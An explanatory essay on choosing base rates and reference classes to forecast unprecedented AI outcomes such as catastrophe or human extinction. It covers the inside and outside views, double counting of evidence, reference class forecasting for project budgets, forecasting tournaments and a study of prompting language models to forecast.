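# Choosing base rates for unprecedented AI outcomes without double counting evidence

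## Base rates, reference classes and outcomes that have never happened

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a set of past cases, called a reference class. An insurer estimating the chance that a particular driver will crash this year starts from the accident record of similar drivers. A forecaster estimating the chance that an AI system will cause a catastrophe has no such record. The outcome is unprecedented, so any base rate has to come from cases of a different kind. Forecasters usually borrow a rate from the most comparable cases and then adjust it for what people know about AI. Either step can go wrong on its own. Forecasters can also double count evidence by adjusting the rate for a fact that it already reflects.

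Regulators, not just researchers, now want such forecasts. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them. They also find that the literature on AI catastrophe is mostly qualitative, with increasingly sophisticated scenarios but few methods for estimating their probabilities.

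### Degrees of belief, odds and evidence

Nobody can rerun the century to see how often an AI catastrophe would happen by a given date, so probability in this setting means a degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the classic definition, in which a person's degree of belief in an event is p if p is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise.

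Some sets of betting prices guarantee a loss. Suppose A and B cannot both occur, and someone prices a bet on each at 0.3 but a bet on "A or B" at only 0.5. An opponent can buy the combined bet for 0.5, sell the two separate bets for a total of 0.6, and keep 0.1 whatever happens. Philosophers call degrees of belief coherent if they obey the probability calculus, which rules out this kind of guaranteed loss.

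Coherence is a weak requirement, since a person can be coherent and still nearly certain of something absurd. Frank Ramsey looked for a stronger one in the 1920s. He asked what degree of belief would be best for the claim that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome, and answered that it will in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. Forecasting with base rates depends on this step from a frequency to a degree of belief.

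In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, recalled that about 40 percent of comparable teams had never finished. That frequency is a base rate. It is also a prior if a forecaster adopts it as the probability that this team will never finish, before considering further evidence.

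Updating a prior is easiest in odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it will not. A probability of 40 percent is odds of 2 to 3. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that the team's leader quits in the first year, and that leaders had quit early in 30 percent of the teams that failed and 10 percent of the teams that finished. The evidence is three times as probable if the team will fail as it is if the team will finish, and this figure of three is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule in odds form is

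posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

so the odds of failure go from 2 to 3 up to 6 to 3, or 2 to 1. The posterior, meaning the probability after the evidence, is about 67 percent.

The same rule in a fuller notation shows where the danger lies:

P(H | E, K) ∝ P(H | K) × P(E | H, K)

H is the hypothesis (the team will fail), E is the new evidence (the leader has quit), and K is everything the forecaster has already used to set the prior. The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "in proportion to". The forecaster calculates the right-hand side for H and for its opposite, then scales the two results to sum to 1. Here the results are 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for H and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for its opposite, so the probability that the team will fail is 0.12 / 0.18, which is again 67 percent.

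K is easy to overlook because it appears in both terms on the right. Suppose Fox had drawn the 40 percent only from teams whose leader had quit early. The leader's departure would then be part of K, so its probability would be 1 whether the team failed or finished. The likelihood ratio would therefore be 1, and the forecast should stay at 40 percent. Double counting means using the same information to move a forecast more than once. A forecaster who multiplied the odds by three anyway would arrive at 67 percent with no new evidence.

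### One case, many classes

Fox had one obvious class to consult, but most cases belong to many classes with different rates. The English logician John Venn examined this problem in the nineteenth century using an imaginary John Smith, who is 30 years old, lives in India and has cancer. In Venn's illustrative figures, 98 in 100 men of that age survive another year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer.

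Members of a narrower class resemble the case more closely, but there are fewer of them. A class that matches John Smith in every respect contains only him, and the counts become too small to trust long before that point. Venn's working rule was to keep widening the class as long as the gain in numbers outweighed the loss in resemblance.

That rule gives no guidance when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen and benefits nine in ten consumptives. These statistics don't settle whether a consumptive Englishman should go, because both can be true whether nearly all consumptive Englishmen die there or nearly all recover. Most people would say that the state of a man's lungs matters more than his place of birth. They would probably be right, but they would be relying on knowledge of causes that isn't in either statistic.

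Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that the first step in finding the probability of a single future event is to choose a class for it, and that different classes would yield different probabilities. This is the reference class problem. Intuitively, the right class is the one that reflects all the relevant evidence, but Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, points out that this is circular, because it is unclear how to tell which evidence is relevant without already appealing to probabilities. The circularity is severe for AI, because someone who has decided that AI resembles the industrial revolution more than it resembles the arrival of a rival species has made much of the forecast before counting any cases.

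Reference classes can give very different priors, depending on how they are interpreted and combined. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) tried different approaches to get a prior for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the full range of human abilities) causing human extinction by 2070. The resulting priors ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

One response is to deny that class frequencies apply to individuals. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of doing so, because the causes in his own life determine whether he will. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) accepts that cases are unique but rejects as too strong the conclusion that class membership never supports an inference.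 Physicians and admissions committees also judge new cases by comparing them with earlier ones. Allport's objection is also much weaker if probability means degree of belief, because the 80 percent then describes what an observer can reasonably expect while the causes remain unknown.

A more recent response is that the reference class problem is not really a problem. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which consists of a simplified description of the case and a model that turns the description into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer, they presumably described her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up the frequency for such women. Other doctors might have chosen another description, or another table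 for the same description, and got a different number. On this account, there is no true probability for these numbers to match, and the choice between methods is practical. A method is calibrated on a set of events if its probabilities add up to the number of events that occur, as when 60 of 100 events forecast at 0.6 occur. Forecasters should pick a method they expect to be calibrated on the events that matter to the decision. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that probabilities are relative to a well-defined experiment and that specifying the experiment removes the ambiguity.

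The argument removes the need to search for a single correct probability. In weather forecasting or insurance, where there are thousands of results, it also tells the forecaster how to choose a reference class. It helps much less with an outcome that has never happened. An AI catastrophe by 2070 is not one run of any well-defined experiment, and calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single forecast. Höltgen concedes that calibration is too much to hope for with only a few predictions about grave events, and claims only that a method's good past record gives some reason to trust its next prediction. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) similarly distinguishes the problem for many predictions at once, which statistical methods can ease, from the problem for a single probability, which they cannot solve. The forecaster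 of an unprecedented outcome faces the second problem, and has to give reasons for the choice of class because it can't be settled by scoring forecasts against outcomes.

### Three ways to lack a precedent

"It has never happened" covers three situations, and the gap in the record is different in each.

Sometimes there has been no comparable trial, meaning an occasion on which the outcome could have occurred. For example, nobody has built an AI system that surpasses people at everything, so there has been no occasion on which people could have lost control of one, and no frequency can be calculated. Any base rate has to come from other kinds of case, such as earlier technologies, and the forecast depends heavily on which of them the forecaster picks.

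Sometimes an event has never happened despite many trials. Developers have released general-purpose AI models for years, and no release has killed millions of people. This record is evidence against a high risk per release, which would probably have caused such a disaster by now, but it does not make the probability zero. How much researchers can infer from such a record depends on what other evidence is available. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the example of asteroids. Nobody has directly observed an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but observers have recorded thousands of small ones, and researchers can extrapolate from these using a model of how frequency falls as impact energy rises. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this method would work for AI, where the main unknowns concern technological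 progress and governance, which nobody knows how to model mathematically.

Sometimes there are many past events, but the process behind them has changed. Cyberattacks have a long record, and security analysts have a standard framework, Factor Analysis of Information Risk, for estimating losses from how often attackers strike, how vulnerable the target is and how much damage follows. Jackson and colleagues argue that the field's frameworks assume human attackers with fairly stable habits, leave out AI systems that act as attackers themselves, and cannot keep up with capabilities that change quickly. A rate calculated precisely from past attacks can therefore be wrong for next year.

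The wording of a question can change which past cases count as instances of the outcome. For a question about cyberattacks that cause a billion dollars of damage, forecasters can draw on many years of human attacks. If the question is limited to attacks that an AI system plans and carries out without human help, most of those cases no longer count as instances, but forecasters can still use them as a reference class to estimate a rate.

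### The outside view and the inside view

Kahneman asked everyone in the room, including Fox, to write down how long the textbook would take. The answers centered on two years. Fox then recalled that, of the other teams, those that finished had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight more years, and the ministry never used it.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky later named the two approaches. The team took the inside view, forecasting from the details of its own project, such as the chapters it had written and the ones still to come. Fox's recollection supplied the outside view, a forecast from the record of similar projects. Fox knew both sets of facts but had not connected them. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a strong tendency among decision makers to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which is why the outside view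 seldom comes to mind unprompted. People now also use "outside view" to mean deference to other people's opinions or a third-person perspective, according to the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, which mentions a 2021 proposal by Kokotajlo to replace both terms with clearer ones.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of that forecast a fluke and does not treat the eight years as proof of the method. He argues more generally that a properly chosen class shows roughly what range of answers is plausible. For a new kind of event, the method's usefulness depends mostly on whether the class is properly chosen. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the accuracy of an inductive forecast depends on how closely the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the new one. They review the classes people have proposed for AI extinction, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents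 with mass deaths, and conclude that none bears on the central uncertainties of whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it.

They overstate this a little. They call the lack of a reference class a matter of degree, and they cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's point that a Greek exit from the eurozone looked unique in 2015 but still belonged to broader classes, such as failed negotiations and forced currency conversions. If resemblance comes in degrees, a forecaster with only a poor class can still start from its base rate, but should put a wide range around it and let other evidence move it a long way. They mainly object to using such numbers to justify public policy, and have no objection to the forecasting itself.

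Ignoring the historical record and reasoning only from the details of AI is no safer. Kahneman's team failed to foresee the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic crises that delayed their book. Each was too improbable to plan for, but the chance that something would go wrong was high. Probabilistic risk assessment, first applied on a large scale in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, is a disciplined form of the inside view. Engineers break an accident into component failures, assign each a probability and combine them. Jackson and colleagues note that the method assumes analysts can identify most ways of failing in advance. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor but doubtful for a general-purpose AI system that operates in an open-ended environment, has opaque decision logic and can fail in ways that conceal its errors.

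Kahneman uses both views in order. He anchors the forecast on the base rate, then adjusts it for case-specific evidence, meaning what is known about the case beyond its membership of the class. Fox rated the textbook team slightly below average, so its prospects were only slightly worse than the base rate. For an AI outcome, the anchor comes from cases that resemble it poorly, and the evidence about AI may have to move the forecast a long way, so it is even more important to know which evidence the anchor already reflects.

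## How accurate forecasts based on reference classes have been

Kahneman's textbook team heard the base rate and carried on as before. In a 2023 interview excerpted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman says that the right forecast was evident at the time and that, "idiotically", he didn't act on it.

A single late textbook is weak evidence, but Kahneman's explanation for it can be tested. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* attributes over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, in which people anchor on their own plans and scenarios. If this is correct, most errors in project forecasts should be optimistic, and adjusting the forecasts to match the record of similar projects should make them more accurate.

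### Budgets for large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at the University of Oxford, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, describes it in three steps. First, the forecaster picks a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics but narrow enough to resemble the new one. Second, the forecaster works out how the outcome, such as the amount by which final cost exceeded the estimate, varied across the class. Third, the forecaster decides where the new project belongs in that distribution and adjusts its estimate to match.

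The adjustment is usually a percentage called an uplift. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) cites Flyvbjerg's figures for rail. Planners would have to add 40 percent to an estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 68 percent for a one-in-ten chance of an overrun. A railway initially estimated at $1 billion would therefore need a budget of $1.4 billion or $1.68 billion, depending on how much risk the funder accepts.

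Britain adopted the procedure early. According to Park, the Treasury made it mandatory in 2003 for its own projects above £40 million and for transport projects above £5 million. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* dates the procedure's introduction in transport to a 2004 guidance report, which made it the standard correction for biased cost estimates. Flyvbjerg describes early applications to the Edinburgh Tram and to London's £15 billion Crossrail line. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg reports that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in April 2005, but Park found that American planners had not taken it up.

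Park then tested whether the British policy had worked. A 2002 review for the Treasury had looked at 50 large public projects from the previous two decades and found that they cost an average of 38 percent more than estimated. Park looked at 39 large transport projects approved after 2003 and completed before 2019, and found an average overrun of 5 percent.

The two samples are not closely matched, because the earlier one covered large public procurement in general and the later one covered only transport. Park also had to leave out canceled projects, which included many of the worst, and cost increases that occurred before the design was complete.

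A smaller overrun also doesn't mean that projects became cheaper. If final costs had stayed the same, adding about 31 percent to every initial estimate would have cut the average overrun from 38 percent to 5 percent. The forecasts would still have improved, because the estimates would nearly match final costs on average. Estimates for individual projects could be far off, though. One British project in Park's sample came in 58 percent under budget and another 176 percent over.

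Cost estimates might also have improved everywhere as construction techniques advanced. To check this, Park looked at 68 American projects from the same years, whose planners had used Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates the range of possible costs by simulating a project's risks many times. American officials set budgets that they expected 70 percent of projects to meet, but only 53 percent did. British officials aimed for 50 percent, and 62 percent of their projects met their budgets. The British forecasts were somewhat closer to their target, missing it by 12 percentage points rather than 17, and they erred by being too cautious. But the two countries differ in other ways, and the comparison can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the forecasting method.

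Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on reference class forecasting and found generally favorable results, with some clear exceptions. Fridgeirsson examined 110 Icelandic transport projects and saw no urgent need for the method, because existing estimates were fairly accurate. Themsen followed a Danish public project worth several billion kroner and found no improvement. He argued that estimators have their own interests, which a statistical technique does not remove. Jenkins and colleagues studied 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Reference class forecasting would have screened out some dams that lost money, but also some that were worth building. The projects' overall economic performance would have been no better.

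An uplift corrects a consistent bias, so it could do little in Iceland, where the estimates had little bias. It also raises the expected cost of every dam in the class by the same proportion, so forecasters need case-specific evidence to identify which dams will cost less than the others.

Cantarelli and colleagues describe a test in which Batselier and Vanhoucke applied four reference classes, ranging from construction in general to office finishing work, to a single construction project. Reference class forecasting beat the other methods only when the class closely resembled the project.

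### Planners who think their project is unique

*Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) examines people who reject the outside view because they believe nothing resembles their project. The researchers collected records of IT projects from 34 organizations and asked the managers of 219 projects how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 10, that their project was unique and therefore difficult to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with about 5 percentage points more cost overrun. The estimated risk of an extreme overrun (76 percent or more) was 37 percent at a rating of 10 and 1 percent at a rating of 1. The researchers found no significant relationship with delays or benefits, though they had less data on both.

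The managers gave their ratings after the projects had ended, so some may have called a project unique because it had gone badly. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out statistically, but they think it more likely that the belief in a project's uniqueness came first and harmed the project.

They also checked whether the managers were right by searching for precedents for the 59 projects with ratings of 7 or more, and found at least one for every project. Managers often confused what was new to them with what was new to the world. One considered a warehouse software installation in the Czech Republic absolutely unique, although the company already ran the same package in nearly 1,000 other places. *The uniqueness trap*, a 2025 article on the same line of research, advises managers who can't find a match to break their project into components and look for precedents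 for those.

People who call an AI catastrophe unprecedented are not necessarily making the same mistake. Every completed IT project has a final cost, so even a loosely related project gives forecasters an example of the outcome they want to predict. Earlier technologies give them no example of an AI catastrophe.

### Forecasting tournaments

Questions about AI catastrophe usually ask whether something will happen, so tests of probabilities are closer to the problem than tests of budgets. Researchers often grade probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

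Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The original version of the score adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so its values for yes-or-no questions are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.

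Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams in four geopolitical forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that ran through all four. Each year, participants chose which of 100 to 150 questions to forecast, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a training group or a control group. The training took less than an hour and covered comparison classes (another name for reference classes), base rates, belief updating, averaging, statistical models and common biases.

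Trained forecasters were 6 to 12 percent more accurate than untrained ones in each of the four years. In the second year, 205 trained forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.34, on a scale from 0 to 2, and 194 untrained ones had 0.39. Forecasters were assigned to training at random, so the training probably caused the difference. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports that forecasters were overconfident by about 3 percent, and that training and teamwork together reduced this to 1 percent.

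It is less clear how much of the gain came from base rates. In the first year, a separate group learned to question assumptions, identify causes and imagine best and worst cases instead of learning about comparison classes. Its scores were 11 percent better than the control group's, compared with 10 percent better for the group that learned about comparison classes.

Chang and colleagues have some more direct evidence on base rates. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Comparison classes were the only principle with a statistically significant link to better scores. But forecasters chose when to use comparison classes, and may have done so mostly on questions with a good historical record, which could have been easier anyway. Chang and colleagues suggest that post-mortems went with poor scores for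 a similar reason, since people tend to conduct them after a bad forecast.

### Language models with instructions to use base rates

An experiment on language models came closer to isolating the effect of base rates. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, tested 38 prompts on four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 100 yes-or-no questions on topics ranging from elections and conflict to the temperature at a French airport. All the answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorized them.

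The control prompt only asked for a probability. Each of the other 37 prompts added or changed an instruction. "Base rate first" asked how often similar events had happened, then told the model to start from that frequency and adjust it for the particular case. "Bayesian reasoning" told the model to start with a prior and update it on specific information.

The main analysis compared each prompt with the control on the same questions and models, and accounted for differences in question difficulty and model ability. With 37 comparisons, a few prompts will look good or bad by luck, so the researchers corrected the p-values for this. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the prompt had no effect. The table gives the results for the control and six of the other prompts, with Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 1.

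| Prompt | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Corrected p-value | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | n/a | n/a | 13.4 points |
| Frequency-based reasoning | −0.014 | 0.774 | 15.2 points |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | 0.774 | 15.9 points |
| Chain of thought (reason step by step) | −0.011 | 0.774 | 17.2 points |
| Multiple reference classes | −0.004 | 0.774 | 13.9 points |
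| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | below 0.001 | 19.9 points |
| Propose-evaluate-select (draft several answers, then choose) | +0.033 | below 0.001 | 17.5 points |

The "base rate first" prompt lowered the Brier score by 0.011, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. In a simpler analysis that ignored differences among questions and models, the gain was 0.016 and significant after correction, but Schoenegger and colleagues consider that analysis less robust. In a second study, they added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and tested combinations of the more promising prompts. Combining "base rate first" with step-by-step reasoning had no measurable effect in the main analysis, and no other prompt produced a significant improvement.

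The harm from "Bayesian reasoning" was much clearer. Across all prompts, the four models had average Brier scores between 0.208 and 0.227, so a loss of 0.030 is about as large as their advantage over always saying 50 percent. In the second study, only one prompt did significant harm in the main analysis, worsening the score by 0.023, and it also involved a kind of updating. Expert human forecasters wrote it to make the model state its odds, reconsider them in light of two or three related statements, and then give final odds.

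The "Bayesian reasoning" prompt produced the most extreme forecasts of any prompt, but the study does not show that double counting was the cause. A model that used the same fact in both its prior and its update would tend to give forecasts that were too extreme, but the models could also have used each fact once and overstated its strength. Schoenegger and colleagues analyzed the final probabilities, which don't show whether a model used any fact twice. Their tentative explanation is that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the reasoning that should go with it. More extreme forecasts are also not necessarily worse, since step-by-step reasoning moved forecasts away from 50 percent too, and the scores were, if anything, slightly better. To find double counting, researchers would have to trace where each fact entered the models' written reasoning.

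All these models date from 2024, so the study doesn't show whether current models benefit from being told to use base rates, or still do worse when told to reason in a Bayesian way.

### From these tests to unprecedented outcomes

All of these tests had either quick results or many completed cases to learn from, and forecasters of an unprecedented AI outcome, such as a catastrophe, have neither. The tournament questions mostly closed within months and the language model questions within weeks, so researchers could score hundreds of forecasts against what happened. Infrastructure projects take years, but planners can learn from dozens or hundreds of completed ones.

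The scores are also a poor guide to accuracy on rare events. Suppose 1 in 100 events of some kind occur, and a forecaster gives each a probability of 1 in 1,000. This tenfold error worsens the average Brier score by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, which is less than a hundredth of the small change from "Base rate first". A method could therefore do well in a tournament and still be wrong by a factor of ten about catastrophes.

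Another difference is that planners' errors have a known direction. Budgets for large projects tend to be too low, so moving an estimate toward what similar past projects cost usually helps. There is no comparable record of forecasts about AI catastrophes, so we don't know whether people tend to overestimate or underestimate the risk. Forecasts of AI progress have a longer record, including some bad misses, but progress and catastrophe are different outcomes.

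Brown, Lux and Cowan, cited by Cantarelli and colleagues, faced a problem closer to this one when they wanted to estimate the cost of fusion power plants, which nobody had built. They proposed a reference class of other projects with similar novelty and complexity. In the 2023 interview, Kahneman advised consulting several classes, trusting the answer more if their estimates are similar, and thinking harder if they aren't. For AI, the estimates can differ enormously, as Freitas Groff's priors for human extinction did.

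Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe how Sweden used an imperfect reference class to set a minimum for cost risk. The government needed to estimate the cost of dismantling its nuclear reactors and storing the waste, when the world had almost no experience of this except after accidents such as Chernobyl. Consultants produced an estimate with a lower risk of cost overruns than ordinary roads and railways have. A senior official found this implausible, because dismantling reactors would take far longer than building a road and hardly anyone had done it. He proposed treating the cost risk of transport projects as a minimum and revising the estimate as experience accumulated, and this became national policy. It was a reasonable way to start, but we won't know how accurate the estimate was for decades.

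The official could use transport projects as a minimum because he had reason to think reactors were riskier. A forecaster can use a base rate as a minimum for AI only with an argument that AI is more dangerous than the comparison cases, or as a maximum only with an argument that it is less dangerous. If the forecaster argues that AI is more dangerous because it is novel, and has already raised the starting rate for that reason, raising the forecast again for novelty would count the same evidence twice.

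## Finding and choosing reference classes for an AI outcome

The Swedish official needed only one comparison class because he wanted a minimum. A forecaster who wants the probability that AI will cause human extinction has dozens of possible classes, with very different rates. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) worked through many of them and arrived at the priors that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Much of that spread comes from choices forecasters make before doing any statistics, so it helps to make those choices in a fixed order and write them down.

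### Settling the question and the rules

The forecaster first defines the event. "AI catastrophe" could mean that everyone dies, that people permanently lose control of their future, or that an accident kills a million people, and these have different base rates. Freitas-Groff estimated both the probability of human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control. The priors for the share ranged from 5 to 60 percent. Using them as priors for extinction would confuse a share with a probability and make the starting estimate far too high.

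The event also needs a severity threshold. In Freitas-Groff's data, 59 percent of American car models had a recall within fifty years of production, but only 8 percent had one for a defect that could kill. A forecaster who treats AI as a product has to decide which kind of recall corresponds to a catastrophe.

Then there are the time span and the conditions. Freitas-Groff's headline range is for extinction by 2070, but many of the fifty-year rates behind it start from the arrival of a new species or technology. To get from one to the other, the forecaster also needs the probability that superhuman AI will arrive:

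P(extinction by 2070) = P(arrival by 2070) × P(extinction by 2070 | arrival by 2070)

Suppose a reference class gives a 4 percent risk of extinction over the fifty years after AI arrives, and a forecaster puts the chance of arrival by 2070 at 50 percent. The probability of extinction by 2070 is then at most 2 percent, and lower if AI arrives late in the period.

The next step is to set rules for which cases belong to a class and what counts as one case. These rules can change a rate greatly. Freitas-Groff looked for "critical" incidents, in which an AI system killed or nearly killed many people, or caused or nearly caused serious disruption on a national scale. About 0.03 percent of all AI companies since 1982 had a reported incident of this kind, compared with 11 percent of major AI companies.

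It is best to write the rules for which cases belong in a reference class before looking at outcomes, because otherwise a forecaster can keep changing them until the rate looks right. This is difficult for AI because forecasters already know the most famous outcomes, such as that humans wiped out many large animals and that no invention has wiped out humans. A partial remedy is to word each rule without mentioning the outcome, for example "every species much more intelligent than those before it", and to include every case that fits, even if nothing dramatic happened.

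The forecaster then lists several classes and records which features of the AI case each one shares and which it lacks. This record helps prevent double counting. If the forecaster chooses the class of newly intelligent species because AI may become more intelligent than people, the base rate already reflects that possibility, so they can't use it again to raise the forecast. They can still use a feature that the class lacks, such as human design, as evidence. The forecaster chooses one class, or divides the weight among several, only after making this record.

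### Narrow classes and broad ones

Lawyers face a similar choice. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who gets cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants her background risk to look low, so she compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The defendant points out that she smokes, and chooses a class with a higher background risk. Neither side offers an absurd class, because jurors would see through it. The jurors therefore have to choose between two plausible classes, and Cheng thinks intuition gives them little help.

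Cheng proposes treating the choice of a reference class as statistical model selection. Suppose a researcher wants to predict students' grades from the hours they study. A straight line might miss a real bend in the data. A very wiggly curve can pass close to every point, but it fits random noise and so predicts new students' grades badly. This is Venn's trade-off between numbers and resemblance, with a very broad class corresponding to the straight line and a very narrow one to the wiggly curve.

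Statisticians have formulas for balancing fit against complexity. One of them is the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities that the model estimates from the data, and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. Lower scores are better. In an invented example, 16 of 40 projects failed. If they form a single class, the model estimates one rate, 40 percent. They can also be split into 20 projects with inexperienced leaders, of which 10 failed, and 20 with experienced leaders, of which 6 failed. The split fits the data better but needs two rates, and it scores 56.2 against 55.8 for the single class, so the single class is slightly better. With 400 projects and the same percentages, the split is much better, scoring 525.6 against 540.4, which shows that more data can justify narrower classes.

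Such criteria can show which of two proposed classes is better, but they can't identify the best possible class. Cheng considers this enough for a court, which only has to decide between the two parties.

Scoring reference classes by how well they predict outcomes in the same data set isn't enough for AI extinction, because no data set contains a human extinction. When every case has the same outcome, a rate of zero fits perfectly no matter how finely the forecaster divides the cases, so the broadest class always scores best, even if a narrower one resembles AI much more closely. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* describes a method for large numbers of predictions that also depends on outcomes. It uses what happened in the cases where two models disagree to correct at least one of the models.

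Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, replies to Cheng with a simpler approach, which is to find the features that correlate with the outcome, drop the redundant ones, and use the cases that share all the remaining features as the reference class. One example is Charles Shonubi, a drug smuggler whose sentence depended on how much heroin he had carried through New York's Kennedy airport on seven earlier trips. The estimate came from the amounts officials had found on other Nigerian smugglers there in the same period. Shonubi also collected tolls on the George Washington Bridge, but there was no reason to think this affected how much he carried.

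Reichenbach recommended "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled", and Franklin adds that irrelevant features should not narrow it further. The reliability of the statistics depends on the number of cases. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of that number, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

Sometimes too few cases, or none, have all the relevant features. This was the difficulty with Venn's consumptive Englishman, and Franklin considers it unsolved. If the rates in the wider classes are close, it hardly matters which one we use. If they are far apart, any mixture of them is unreliable, and people may have to argue about which feature matters more.

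Forecasters have the same problem with superhuman AI. It would be a technology, a commercial product and an agent more intelligent than people, and no past case combines all three.

### Six classes for superhuman AI

Freitas-Groff used six main classes. For five of them, the table gives the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) and the geometric mean of the estimated probabilities of extinction over fifty years. The geometric mean comes from multiplying the estimates together and taking a root, so a single tiny estimate can lower it a lot. For estimates of 10 percent and 0.001 percent, the arithmetic mean is about 5 percent and the geometric mean is 0.1 percent.

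| Class | What it shares with superhuman AI | Main weakness | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | More capable than those already there | Evolved, and may cause extinctions in other ways | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known extinction threats | People argue that they could end humanity | Many are accidents with no goals behind them | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Past inventions | New technologies that might have seemed threatening | Opinions differ on which ones seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
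| Current AI systems | The same broad technology | Less capable, with few recorded deaths | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Product defects | Products that can fail dangerously | Their failures don't threaten everyone | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| Governments and corporations | Arguably more intelligent than any individual | They consist of people | No estimate | No estimate |

The species class comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and he suggested that our fate could come to depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way. We can use the extinction record to test whether greater intelligence usually has this effect. The record also provides some evidence about whether it matters how suddenly the more intelligent species arrives. Humans seem to have wiped out 62 to 80 percent of large animal species in the Americas and Australia,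 where they arrived suddenly, but only 11 to 26 percent in Africa and Eurasia.

The estimates for known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons, come from models, not from observed frequencies of human extinction. For bioterrorism, researchers extended the pattern of deaths in past attacks to an attack that kills 8 billion people, which gave a yearly probability of about 1 in 90,000. Freitas-Groff expects this class to understate the risk from AI, because an agent pursuing a goal is more likely than an accident to kill everyone. But the class could also overstate the risk, because scientists have studied whether an asteroid could cause extinction in much more detail than whether AI could.

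No past invention has caused human extinction, so the 3.9 percent for inventions depends heavily on a statistical assumption.

Current AI systems may look like the most natural class, but Freitas-Groff considers them uninformative about extinction. By 2023, at most a few dozen recorded incidents had involved an AI system killing people. Freitas-Groff fitted several curves to the incidents and extended them to 8 billion deaths. The normal curve gave a yearly probability of zero, while a Pareto curve, which allows for rare extremes, gave up to 1 in 10,000. None of the curves passed a test of fit. (The geometric mean is higher than the arithmetic mean for this class because Freitas-Groff replaced the zeros before calculating it.)

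Estimates in the product class vary even more, from about a 1 in 5 billion chance of death from defective meat to the 59 percent of car models with a recall. An average over such different things is hard to interpret.

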